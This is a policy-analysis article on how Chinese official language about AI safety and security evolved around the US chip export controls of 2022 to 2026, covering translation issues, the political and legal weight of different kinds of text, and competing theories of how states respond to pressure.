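# Chinese official language on AI safety since the 2022 US chip export controls

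## What counts as official AI safety language in China

Official AI safety language in China is what the Communist Party, the government and the standards bodies under them publish about risks from artificial intelligence. It ranges from single clauses in party decisions to long technical lists of hazards, and the earliest important example dates from 2017. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has since revised those restrictions several times. Judging whether American pressure made Beijing more or less attentive to the dangers of AI means tracing how these texts changed, which requires some knowledge of how to read them.

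Statements by Chinese scientists and companies fall outside the definition, even when the speaker is close to those in power. Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, lectured the party leadership on AI in 2018. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors warned that an AI system able to keep improving itself would bring catastrophe unless people found countermeasures. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) counts the paper as an early sign of what influential scientists thought, but adds that it was unclear at first whether such worries had reached the government. Chinese professors sit on official advisory bodies and often have more influence on policy than their American peers. Their views can become official language, but they are only evidence about the debate until a party or state body publishes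 them.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". On 31 October 2018 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China must ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. The state-media site dbw.cn (2018) translated this as "safe, reliable and controllable". DigiChina, a group of scholars who translate Chinese technology policy, used "secure, reliable, and controllable" in its *Translation* (2018) of the official Chinese report. "Safe" suggests a machine that works as intended, while "secure" suggests protection against enemies. Both translations are defensible, but Xi also spoke of safeguarding national security in the same passage, which slightly favours "secure".

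Even one team of translators can use both "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word *anquan* (安全). The State Council, China's cabinet, used the phrase *anquan jianguan* (安全监管) twice in its 2017 plan for AI, *新一代人工智能发展规划*. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "safety supervision" where the phrase follows a mention of robots, and "security supervision" in the heading of a section that opens with national security and state secrets. In a later document, the translators wrote "safe/secure" instead of choosing one word.

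Official English tends to favour "safe". Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, wrote in the state-run *China Daily* that AI principles published by an expert committee that year would promote "safe, controllable and responsible use". The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, chose "safety" for the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in 2024, but used "security" in the opening principle, which puts "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese uses *anquan* throughout. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in their *China x AI Reference list*, warn that official English versions of Chinese documents sometimes differ meaningfully from the originals. The word "safety" in an official English text is therefore only weak evidence of which risk officials had in mind, though it is good evidence of what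 they wanted foreigners to read.

Much of what Chinese regulators classify as *anquan* is content control, which means keeping AI output within the party's political limits. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, examined a standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One of the key bodies behind the standard helped write a set of sample questions that classifies efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity".

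*Anquan* also covers cybersecurity, the protection of AI systems and their data against attack, theft and tampering. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a 2024 draft of the same generative AI standard as dealing partly with cybersecurity but mainly with content the party finds objectionable. In an earlier version, from February 2024, the drafters had added a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software, which extended *anquan* to concerns about suppliers.

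When Western researchers speak of AI safety, they usually have catastrophic risk in mind. This means harm on a very large scale, chiefly from AI-aided mass-casualty weapons, severe cyberattacks, or an AI system that acts beyond effective human oversight. The Chinese term for this last danger, loss of control (*shikong*, 失控), is also imprecise, because officials use it for a technology, or its misuse, getting out of hand as well.

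"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is also ambiguous. For years senior leaders repeated the formula "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems. Xi's 2018 speech supports this reading, since he also demanded that core AI technologies be "firmly grasped in our own hands". In April 2025 he called for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) AI system, in CSET's translation, while urging mastery of high-end chips and basic software. An AI system that is controllable in this sense does not depend on foreign suppliers, but its operators could still lose control of it.

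Analysts disagree about how much common ground the vocabulary implies. Sheehan argued in 2024 that Chinese officials had begun to take up the extreme risks that worry Western scientists. The China Media Project answers that observers are reading agreement into a shared term, and that regulators still put the political security of the regime first. Both sides can cite documents, because different bodies use the same word for different risks. The harms listed beside *anquan* in a passage help show which risks the drafters meant. Rumours and separatism indicate a concern with content, while epidemics or machines that resist shutdown indicate something closer to catastrophe. If a passage lists no harms, the word alone is very weak evidence of either meaning.

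### Who issued the text, and what it binds

A sentence about AI risk is much stronger evidence of China's official position in a party decision than in a think-tank report. The table ranks the main kinds of text by political authority, highest first.

| Kind of text | What it commits the state to | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of the party's Central Committee | A direction that all ministries must follow; no duties for companies until a ministry writes rules | Domestic |
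| Politburo readouts and speeches by Xi | Priorities for officials, usually without deadlines or penalties | Domestic, except for speeches at international meetings |
| Laws and regulations | Duties for companies, with penalties | Domestic |
| Foreign Ministry initiatives | A diplomatic position; no duties for Chinese companies | Foreign |
| Standards frameworks | Nothing binding; a catalogue of risks and recommended measures | Domestic industry, and foreign readers through official English versions |
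| Reports by state think tanks | Nothing; a sign of what advisers are proposing | Officials, industry and foreign experts |

A Chinese document's political authority does not determine its legal force. The Central Committee sets the course for economic and social policy in documents such as the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years. A clause on AI in such a document obliges every ministry to take the subject seriously, but no regulator can fine a company for breaching it. Breaching a ministry's regulation, which ranks far lower, can cost a company money within weeks.

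It is easy to read too much or too little into Politburo study sessions. The Politburo holds one roughly every six weeks, according to CSET (2025), with a lecture on a single policy issue from at least one outside expert and a speech by Xi. Through April 2025, only two sessions had been about AI, one in 2018 and the other in April 2025, so the choice of topic was already a signal. Yiyi Lu, a scholar quoted by DigiChina, says the sessions' uses include sending signals to lower officials, building consensus among the leaders and polishing the leaders' image. Outsiders learn little of what is said in them. In both years the fullest public account was a report by the state news agency Xinhua, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, and in 2018 official media gave much less detail in English than in Chinese.

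China had no comprehensive AI law as of mid-2025. Two groups of scholars had drafted one, but Wagner and colleagues stress that both drafts are unofficial and that the legislature's plan for 2025 did not include such a law. The binding rules on AI come from government departments, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, the Ministry of Science and Technology led on AI from 2017 to early 2020, while the CAC had only a minor role. The CAC then expanded from managing online content into cybersecurity, data and algorithms, and overtook the ministry. Its rules reflect this history. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, analyzed China's three early AI regulations clause by clause and found that information control was a central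 goal of all three. A lack of catastrophic risk in CAC regulations may therefore reflect the regulator's specialty as much as the leadership's view.

Foreign Ministry initiatives set out what China wants from other countries. The best known is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a short list of principles for governing AI internationally. Xi presented it in person, so it carries more weight in China than most diplomatic papers.

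TC260 drafts China's AI safety and security standards under the CAC's guidance. Its safety framework is advisory and partly a diplomatic text, since its stated purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The committee's generative AI standard covers a narrower range of dangers and is mostly about content, but companies have to satisfy it. They must file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it in China, and the China Media Project reports that the model must meet the CAC's standards to be approved.

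Two kinds of text do not fit neatly into the table. A State Council plan is among the government's highest-ranking documents and assigns tasks to ministries, but it places no direct duties on companies. Principles from an official expert committee resemble a standards framework in force, in that the state has endorsed them without committing itself to anything. Think tanks such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, are further removed from decision-making and contribute ideas to rules that others write.

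### What officials had said by October 2022

Any claim that attention to AI safety rose or fell after the chip controls needs a baseline. By October 2022, Chinese officials had published a lot about *anquan* but very little about catastrophic risk. The main texts on AI contain no explicit mention of AI-aided weapons of mass destruction, and only three short phrases that come close to describing loss of control.

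The earliest of the three is in the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the problems it listed were mostly familiar: lost jobs, strain on law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and disturbance of international norms. It told ministries to study the effects of AI on national security and secrecy, set up an early-warning mechanism, and be able to assess and control AI *anquan* by 2025. Its priority was employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. A passage on global governance called for study of "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a major problem common to all countries. The plan did not define the phrase, but *yihua* is the Chinese term for alienation in the Marxist sense, in which something people have made comes to dominate them, so it may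 well have meant machines turning on their makers.

The 2017 plan also sets a research goal of hybrid human-machine systems whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and does not suggest that this could be a hazard. It lists high-end chips among China's weaknesses, five years before Washington restricted them. The wish for self-reliance in chips therefore predates the controls, though the controls may have strengthened it.

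Xi's 2018 study session gave the subject authority but did not make it more specific. Most of the speech, in DigiChina's translation, is about growth, core technology and industrial upgrading. Near the end, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", without naming any in particular, and to work on law and ethics.

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, a body connected to the Ministry of Science and Technology, gave more detail in eight principles issued in June 2019. Under the one headed "Secure/safe and controllable" in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the committee said AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, robust and resistant to tampering, which a Western engineer would recognise as technical safety. Under the last principle, it asked for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". This wording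 implies that danger grows with capability, an idea basic to most arguments about catastrophic risk, but the committee did not specify which dangers it expected.

The same committee came closest in September 2021, in its ethical norms for AI. The key sentence in CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), is "Ensure that AI is always under human control". Just before it, the committee gave people the right to terminate an AI system's operation at any time. Sheehan calls this the first hint that worries about the most capable systems were entering policy. But the committee may have been thinking of customers facing an automated service, since the sentence closes a list of what look like users' rights, including the rights to refuse an AI service and to withdraw from an interaction. The committee also asked readers neither to underestimate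 nor to exaggerate ethical risks, and CSET's translators point out that it specified no enforcement or punishments. Still, Xi's 2023 initiative contains almost the same sentence about human control, so that line has a Chinese source a year older than the chip controls.

In March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on ethics in science and technology, the highest-ranking text of the period to treat AI as an area of special concern. According to Sheehan's survey, the opinions listed AI alongside the life sciences and medicine, and focused on the internal ethics procedures that scientists and developers should follow. Detailed procedures for AI came only in April 2026, when China released a trial regulation on AI ethics review, as Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* (2026) reports.

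At the end of 2021, the CAC and three other departments issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The party had worried since 2017 that news apps such as ByteDance's were letting software decide what citizens read. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), the rules require providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days of launch and undergo a security assessment. The rules also make providers responsible for "algorithmic security" (算法安全), which covers user registration, vetting of published information, data protection, action against fraud, ethics review and incident handling. Nothing in the rules covers loss of control or weapons. They do include protections for delivery workers, children and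 the elderly, and companies that break the rules face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,500 to 15,000 dollars).

The next binding rules, on deepfakes and other synthetic media, took a similar approach, requiring labels for synthetic content and banning fake news. The CAC and two other departments completed them on 25 November 2022, seven weeks after the chip controls and five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had published a draft in January, so work on the rules began before both events.

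## The US chip controls and what they might have changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American technology needs an export licence. Since October 2022 it has used this authority to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can buy, build or rent, and it tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. Since then the US has both loosened and tightened its policy, sometimes within weeks, and China has added import limits of its own. The exact dates matter because a Chinese text can only be a reaction to a rule that came before it or that its drafters expected.

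### Three rounds of tightening, 2022 to 2024

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022 and set out their terms in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or goods for its supercomputers and advanced chip factories. The factory rule applied to plants making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS set a "presumption of denial" for Chinese-owned plants, meaning it would normally refuse the licence. Americans also needed permission to help make chips at some Chinese plants. The restrictions on manufacturing equipment took effect on 7 October, those on Americans' work on 12 October, and those on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

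Washington justified the controls mainly on military grounds. BIS said that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, a target from the State Council's 2017 plan. BIS did not mention AI accidents or loss of control. Its one demand of Beijing, in a companion rule, was that American officials be able to check promptly how Chinese companies use American goods. If Beijing kept blocking the checks, BIS could put the companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

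The next day, Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. She said the measures violated fair competition and international trade rules, and would isolate the United States without holding back China's development. In December 2022, China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. These complaints were about trade and the right to develop, and neither government had yet connected the controls to the safety of AI systems.

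The next round, on 17 October 2023, closed gaps in the first. In 2022 BIS had restricted a chip only if both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips exceeded set limits. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, kept selling to China legally by offering versions with slower connections. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the new rule dropped the connection test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old processing limit or a new limit on "performance density", which is roughly processing power per area of silicon. BIS also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, to stop them buying through foreign subsidiaries. It exempted chips for consumer products. BIS said the chip rule would take effect on 16 November, while CM Trade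 Law (2026), the international trade law blog of the firm Crowell & Moring, dates the worldwide requirement to 17 November.

On 2 December 2024 BIS turned to China's ability to make its own AI chips. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2024) announced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It now stated openly that it wanted to slow China's development of advanced AI with military potential and hinder the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. China responded at once, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2024), by banning in principle exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and planning stricter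 reviews of graphite exports.

Part of the 2024 rationale overlaps with AI safety. BIS warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many safety researchers want governments to manage these catastrophic risks together, but BIS cited them as a reason to keep the technology from China. A Chinese official who read the release could reasonably have concluded that American talk of catastrophic risk and American efforts to hold China back were part of the same policy.

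### Withdrawals and reversals in 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide export rule. Most countries could import controlled chips up to a national allocation, while close allies faced few limits. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, if the model used at least 10^26 computing operations in training and its weights were not available for anyone to download. The rule changed little for direct sales to China, since BIS kept the presumption of denial for any quantity. Its main effect on China would have come through third countries, where Chinese companies could obtain or rent American chips.

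BIS announced the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, the effective date given in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and published it on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected to the rule's burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries. Nothing in the explanation suggests a concession to Beijing. On the same day, BIS warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. The withdrawal therefore counts as a loosening for much of the world, but hardly for China. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026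 that companies headquartered in China still needed licences wherever they operated.

Meanwhile the administration had restricted sales of a single product and then allowed them again. This was the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to fit within the 2023 limits. According to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), the US government told the company directly on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or anything with similar memory or connection speeds, to China. On 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials said they feared that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

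The reversal came in July but was slow to take effect. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington began issuing licences that month. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, the company said that the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and that some customers had since received licences. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20 chips under them. The administration had also announced that it would take 15% of the revenue, but had not published a regulation requiring this. For a study of Chinese reactions, July 2025 therefore marks a political signal, which had brought Chinese companies no additional chips by the end of August.

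### The H200 permissions and the remote-access rule

President Trump went further after a summit with Xi in 2025 and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. BIS wrote this into its rules on 15 January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and guard against misuse through remote access. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the chips, which a Taiwanese company makes, carried a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States on the way to China.

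Congressional records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July the senior BIS official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences, and most of the chips that Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

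By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited by AsiaOne. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. China's shortage of American chips in 2026 was therefore partly its own government's choice, made to reduce dependence on the United States.

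BIS (2026) most recently tightened the controls on 15 November 2026, when it announced a rule on remote access that it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, and the rule aims to stop this workaround. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

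Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned buyers. In the same rule, BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule, which it had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

### Jervis's two models of pressure

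In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis compared two accounts of how states respond to pressure. The two accounts imply opposite policies, and much of the American argument over chip controls repeats the disagreement between them.

In the spiral model, no authority stands above states, so each must protect itself, and most means of protection also threaten others. When one state arms for defence, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and the first state may end up less secure. Jervis added a psychological step. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that the other side knows it too, so they take its build-up as proof of aggression rather than as a response to their own. Hostility hardens with each round. The usual example is the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. The model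 implies that a state should reassure the other side and make concessions that it can return.

In the deterrence model, the danger comes from a state that wants to expand and doubts its opponents' resolve. It tests them, often over something small. If they give way, it expects them to do so again and asks for more. By the time they decide to resist, it no longer believes they will, and a war that nobody planned may follow. The standard example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. The recommended policy is to stand firm early, even over minor matters.

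Jervis thought neither model was true of all conflicts. The other state's intentions matter most, because firmness can stop an aggressor but frightens a state that mainly wants security. However, an angry response to pressure fits both cases, so a believer in the spiral model sees fear in it, while a believer in deterrence sees a need for more pressure.

The dispute over chips has some features of a spiral. Washington restricted chips and chipmaking tools, China worked harder to replace them, and BIS then cited China's drive for self-sufficiency as a reason for its December 2024 controls. China responded with its ban on mineral exports. But part of China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the 2022 controls, and a spiral over hardware could also leave Chinese statements about AI safety unchanged.

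### What each theory predicts for safety language

Jervis wrote about arms and threats of war, and applying his models to statements on AI safety requires extra assumptions. For the spiral model, the main one is that Chinese leaders think caution slows development. On this model, the controls make them fear lasting inferiority, so catching up becomes a matter of national security, and officials who want to restrain the technology lose arguments. Texts published after the US tightens the controls should then contain less about catastrophic risk.

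The same model also allows a second response, in which Chinese officials keep using safety language but change what they mean by it. Chinese leaders who regard their own aims as peaceful will find American fears of Chinese AI insincere, and may see warnings about dangerous AI as a trick to keep China behind. In official texts, they would then accuse Washington of using safety as a pretext, and would increasingly use *anquan* (安全) to refer to secure supplies of chips and software. A count of the word would not show this shift, and could even make it look like growing concern about dangerous AI.

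The deterrence model assumes that China sees safety talks, or limits on its own AI, as something it can trade. In this model, China would rather pursue its own aims in AI without restraint, but chip controls make that harder, so it joins talks and adopts some of the language that the US government favours. Once the US eases the controls, the incentive disappears, and Chinese officials lose interest or ask for more chips.

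This prediction has a serious difficulty. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between states, distinguished deterrence, which discourages an action, from "compellence", which forces a state to act. He thought compellence was harder, partly because the target must know what to do and must trust that the pressure will stop once it complies. When BIS announced the controls, it never offered chips in return for AI safety measures. The conditions on the H200 concerned American supply, testing and misuse, and applied mostly to exporters. If pressure did bring China into safety talks, Chinese leaders must have guessed that talking might win relief from the controls, or heard so from American diplomats. The deterrence model would be easier to test if Washington had made a clear offer.

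A third possibility is that the official language reacted little or not at all to the controls. It would then have changed because of new AI capabilities, lobbying by Chinese scientists, the party's calendar of plenums and plans, competition between ministries, and China's wish to lead developing countries on AI governance. In that case, changes in the language should line up with these causes however chip policy changes. They should also have roots in texts older than the controls, such as the sentence about human control that an expert committee published in 2021.

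| What to look for | Spiral model | Deterrence model | No reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts after a tightening | Less on catastrophic risk, or safety described as an American pretext | More readiness to talk, and wording closer to Washington's | No consistent change |
| Texts after a loosening | Slow recovery of safety language and cooperation | Fading interest in talks and limits | No consistent change |
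| Meaning of *anquan* | Moves towards supply chains and self-reliance | Moves towards risks that Washington raises | Depends on the body that issues the text |
| Timing of changes | Follows the chip rules, perhaps after a delay | Follows the chip rules and offers of relief | Follows AI advances and Chinese politics |

### Evidence that cannot decide between the theories

Official complaints about the controls are easy to quote, but they do little to show which of the three theories is right, because a government whose companies lose access to a product will object whatever it thinks about AI safety. Official praise for self-reliance has the same problem, since a frightened state wants its own chips but an ambitious one would want them too, even without controls.

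An increase in safety language after 2022 would count against the simple spiral prediction, but it would not show whether the controls had deterred Beijing or Beijing had not reacted to them. AI systems became much more capable while BIS was tightening the rules, and ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls, so Beijing would have had new reasons to worry about AI even without them. Another possible explanation, outside both of Jervis's models, is that the controls made restraint more attractive to Beijing without frightening it or making it yield, because a country that is behind in a race has an interest in slowing the leader.

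A decline in official talk of AI's dangers would be just as hard to interpret. It would fit a spiral, but Chinese leaders might also say less because the economy was weak and they hoped AI would revive it. Willingness to hold talks is also ambiguous, since a state might attend to seek either relief from pressure or reassurance. No change would suggest that the controls had no effect, although opposite effects on different ministries could also have cancelled out.

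Washington's relaxations of the controls are more informative, because the theories predict different responses to them. If there is a spiral, easing the controls should slow it and make Chinese officials more cooperative on safety, whereas under deterrence it should make them less cooperative. There are only two clear cases, the H20 reversal of July 2025 and the H200 permissions that followed from the end of that year. They are hard to interpret because both came with financial conditions and Beijing kept out most of the H200s. The H20 reversal also came in the same month as the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China makes announcements on AI governance every year.

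Dates can also mislead because a party decision or a technical framework takes months to draft. A text published soon after a change in the controls may therefore not be a response to it, as with China's 2022 rules on synthetic media. The strongest evidence of a reaction would be a passage missing from a draft but present in a final text published after the controls changed, especially in a domestic document that binds officials. New wording found only in speeches to foreigners would suggest that Beijing was bargaining or seeking other countries' support, while its priorities at home stayed the same.

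## The first year after the controls and the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

On 16 November 2022, less than six weeks after BIS announced the first chip controls, Chinese diplomats submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a UN meeting on conventional weapons (Wang, 2022, "Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence", *China Daily*). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, so the paper shows what the Foreign Ministry was willing to say about AI risk before the chatbot boom.

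The Chinese central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), written by its diplomats, asked governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios", set up an early-warning mechanism and apply "tiered and categorized management", with stricter oversight for some types of AI than others. It also asked them to make developers "avoid premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences" and keep AI under human control at all times. An expert committee had already called for human control in 2021, at the end of what looked like a list of users' rights. The position paper included it in a section on research and development, beside algorithm security and traceability, so it applied to the people who build AI systems. This is closer to what Western researchers mean by preventing loss of control. But the paper did not describe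 any way control might fail, and it called the risks that governments should identify "potential ethical risks".

In the paper, the ministry also urged governments to oppose "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. It named neither chips nor the United States, though the new controls are a plausible target. If they were the target, the ministry responded by adding a grievance to its safety language without cutting that language back.

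### The Politburo and the National Security Commission

The party leadership took up general AI on 28 April 2023, at a Politburo meeting on the economy. No earlier Politburo readout had promoted the technology, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people across most tasks. Lower-ranking officials had already used the term. Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* mentions an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing's city government began funding in 2021.

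The Politburo devoted one sentence to AI. In Heide's translation, officials should attach importance to developing general AI, build an innovation ecosystem, and attach importance to "risk prevention". The state news agency Xinhua published two English versions of the last phrase within a week. *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) says officials should "ward off risks", while the fuller *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) says they should remain "on high alert against risks". The Chinese is milder than the second version, since it uses the same verb, "attach importance to", for both risk prevention and development.

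The sentence on general AI in the Politburo readout is good evidence that China's leaders wanted the country to build the technology, but weak evidence that they feared catastrophe. It comes from a passage on industrial policy, directly after self-reliance in technology, electric cars and charging stations. The Politburo did not say which AI risks it meant, and the other risks in the readout are mostly financial, such as weak banks and local government debt. Jiang and Feng wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that China's leaders had gone public with their concerns about artificial general intelligence, which is a lot to conclude from one clause.

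Beijing's city government turned the sentence into policy within weeks, in two documents that Heide summarises. The city described its need for computing power as "urgent" and planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre, and to draw more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Heide thinks the American controls had probably made the chip shortage worse. In the same documents, the city said it wanted independent bodies to develop tests for AI models, and it supported research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means making an AI system do what people intend and is a technical safety goal in the Western sense.

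On 30 May, Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the party body that oversees security policy. AI appeared in a list of five tasks, after "political security" and before a national early-warning system for security risks. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) translated the task as improving "the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", but Heide translated the AI part as "AI safety governance". The phrase in Xinhua's Chinese report is 网络数据人工智能安全治理, which strings together networks, data, AI and *anquan*. Foreign news coverage, such as AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023), gave AI more prominence than the commission had.

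When the commission told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios", it was referring to national security as a whole. AI appears in the same phrase as networks and data, so the commission was probably thinking of cybersecurity and the control of information. Even so, the readout shows that the party's top security body now considered AI important enough to name among its main tasks.

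### How the generative AI rules softened

The clearest change in binding policy in the first year after the controls was a loosening. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It took comments until 10 May and issued the final rules with six other departments on 13 July. They took effect on 15 August.

The final rules relaxed a provision on training data. The draft, which appears in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), required companies to be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text that include errors, fiction and contradictory opinions, so no developer could honestly give such a guarantee. Singer and Sheehan call the standard effectively impossible.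 The final rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), only require companies to take "effective measures" to improve the data in these respects. The CAC similarly relaxed the draft's requirement that output be "true and accurate".

The CAC also narrowed the scope of the rules. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applied to the research and development of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese wording leaves some doubt about whether the draft covered research that never led to a public service. The final rules explicitly exempted companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

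The CAC's draft also gave companies three months to retrain a model, or take similar steps, so that it would not repeat forbidden output, and set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied. The final rules dropped both the deadline and these fines. The draft had required a security assessment before any generative AI product served the public, but the final rules required one only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

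The political limits on content hardly changed. Companies still had to uphold "core socialist values", and the final list of banned material was slightly longer. Its additions included harm to the nation's image. The CAC also gained a way to have foreign services blocked if they broke the rules. Its main concession was to drop the demand for perfect compliance.

Singer and Sheehan attribute the softening partly to pressure from inside China. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The economy was weak, with growth of 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, signed the final rules directly after the CAC, which suggests that economic officials had gained influence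 over the rules. The Politburo called for support for innovation in general AI in the middle of the comment period, which may have signaled to the CAC that it should soften the rules.

*Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) also finds more emphasis on development in the final version. It cites the legal scholar Liming Wang, who argued that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically, which implies that a looser rule would make the country more secure.

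The contribution of the chip controls is harder to judge. Singer and Sheehan include them among the pressures on Beijing because in late 2022 they looked like a major and perhaps existential threat to Chinese AI. This fits their broader theory that a sense of technological weakness loosens regulation. But the CAC wrote its strict draft six months after the controls began, and Washington announced no major new chip rule between April and July. The controls alone had not made the regulator lenient, though they may have helped the scholars, companies and economic officials who later argued for leniency.

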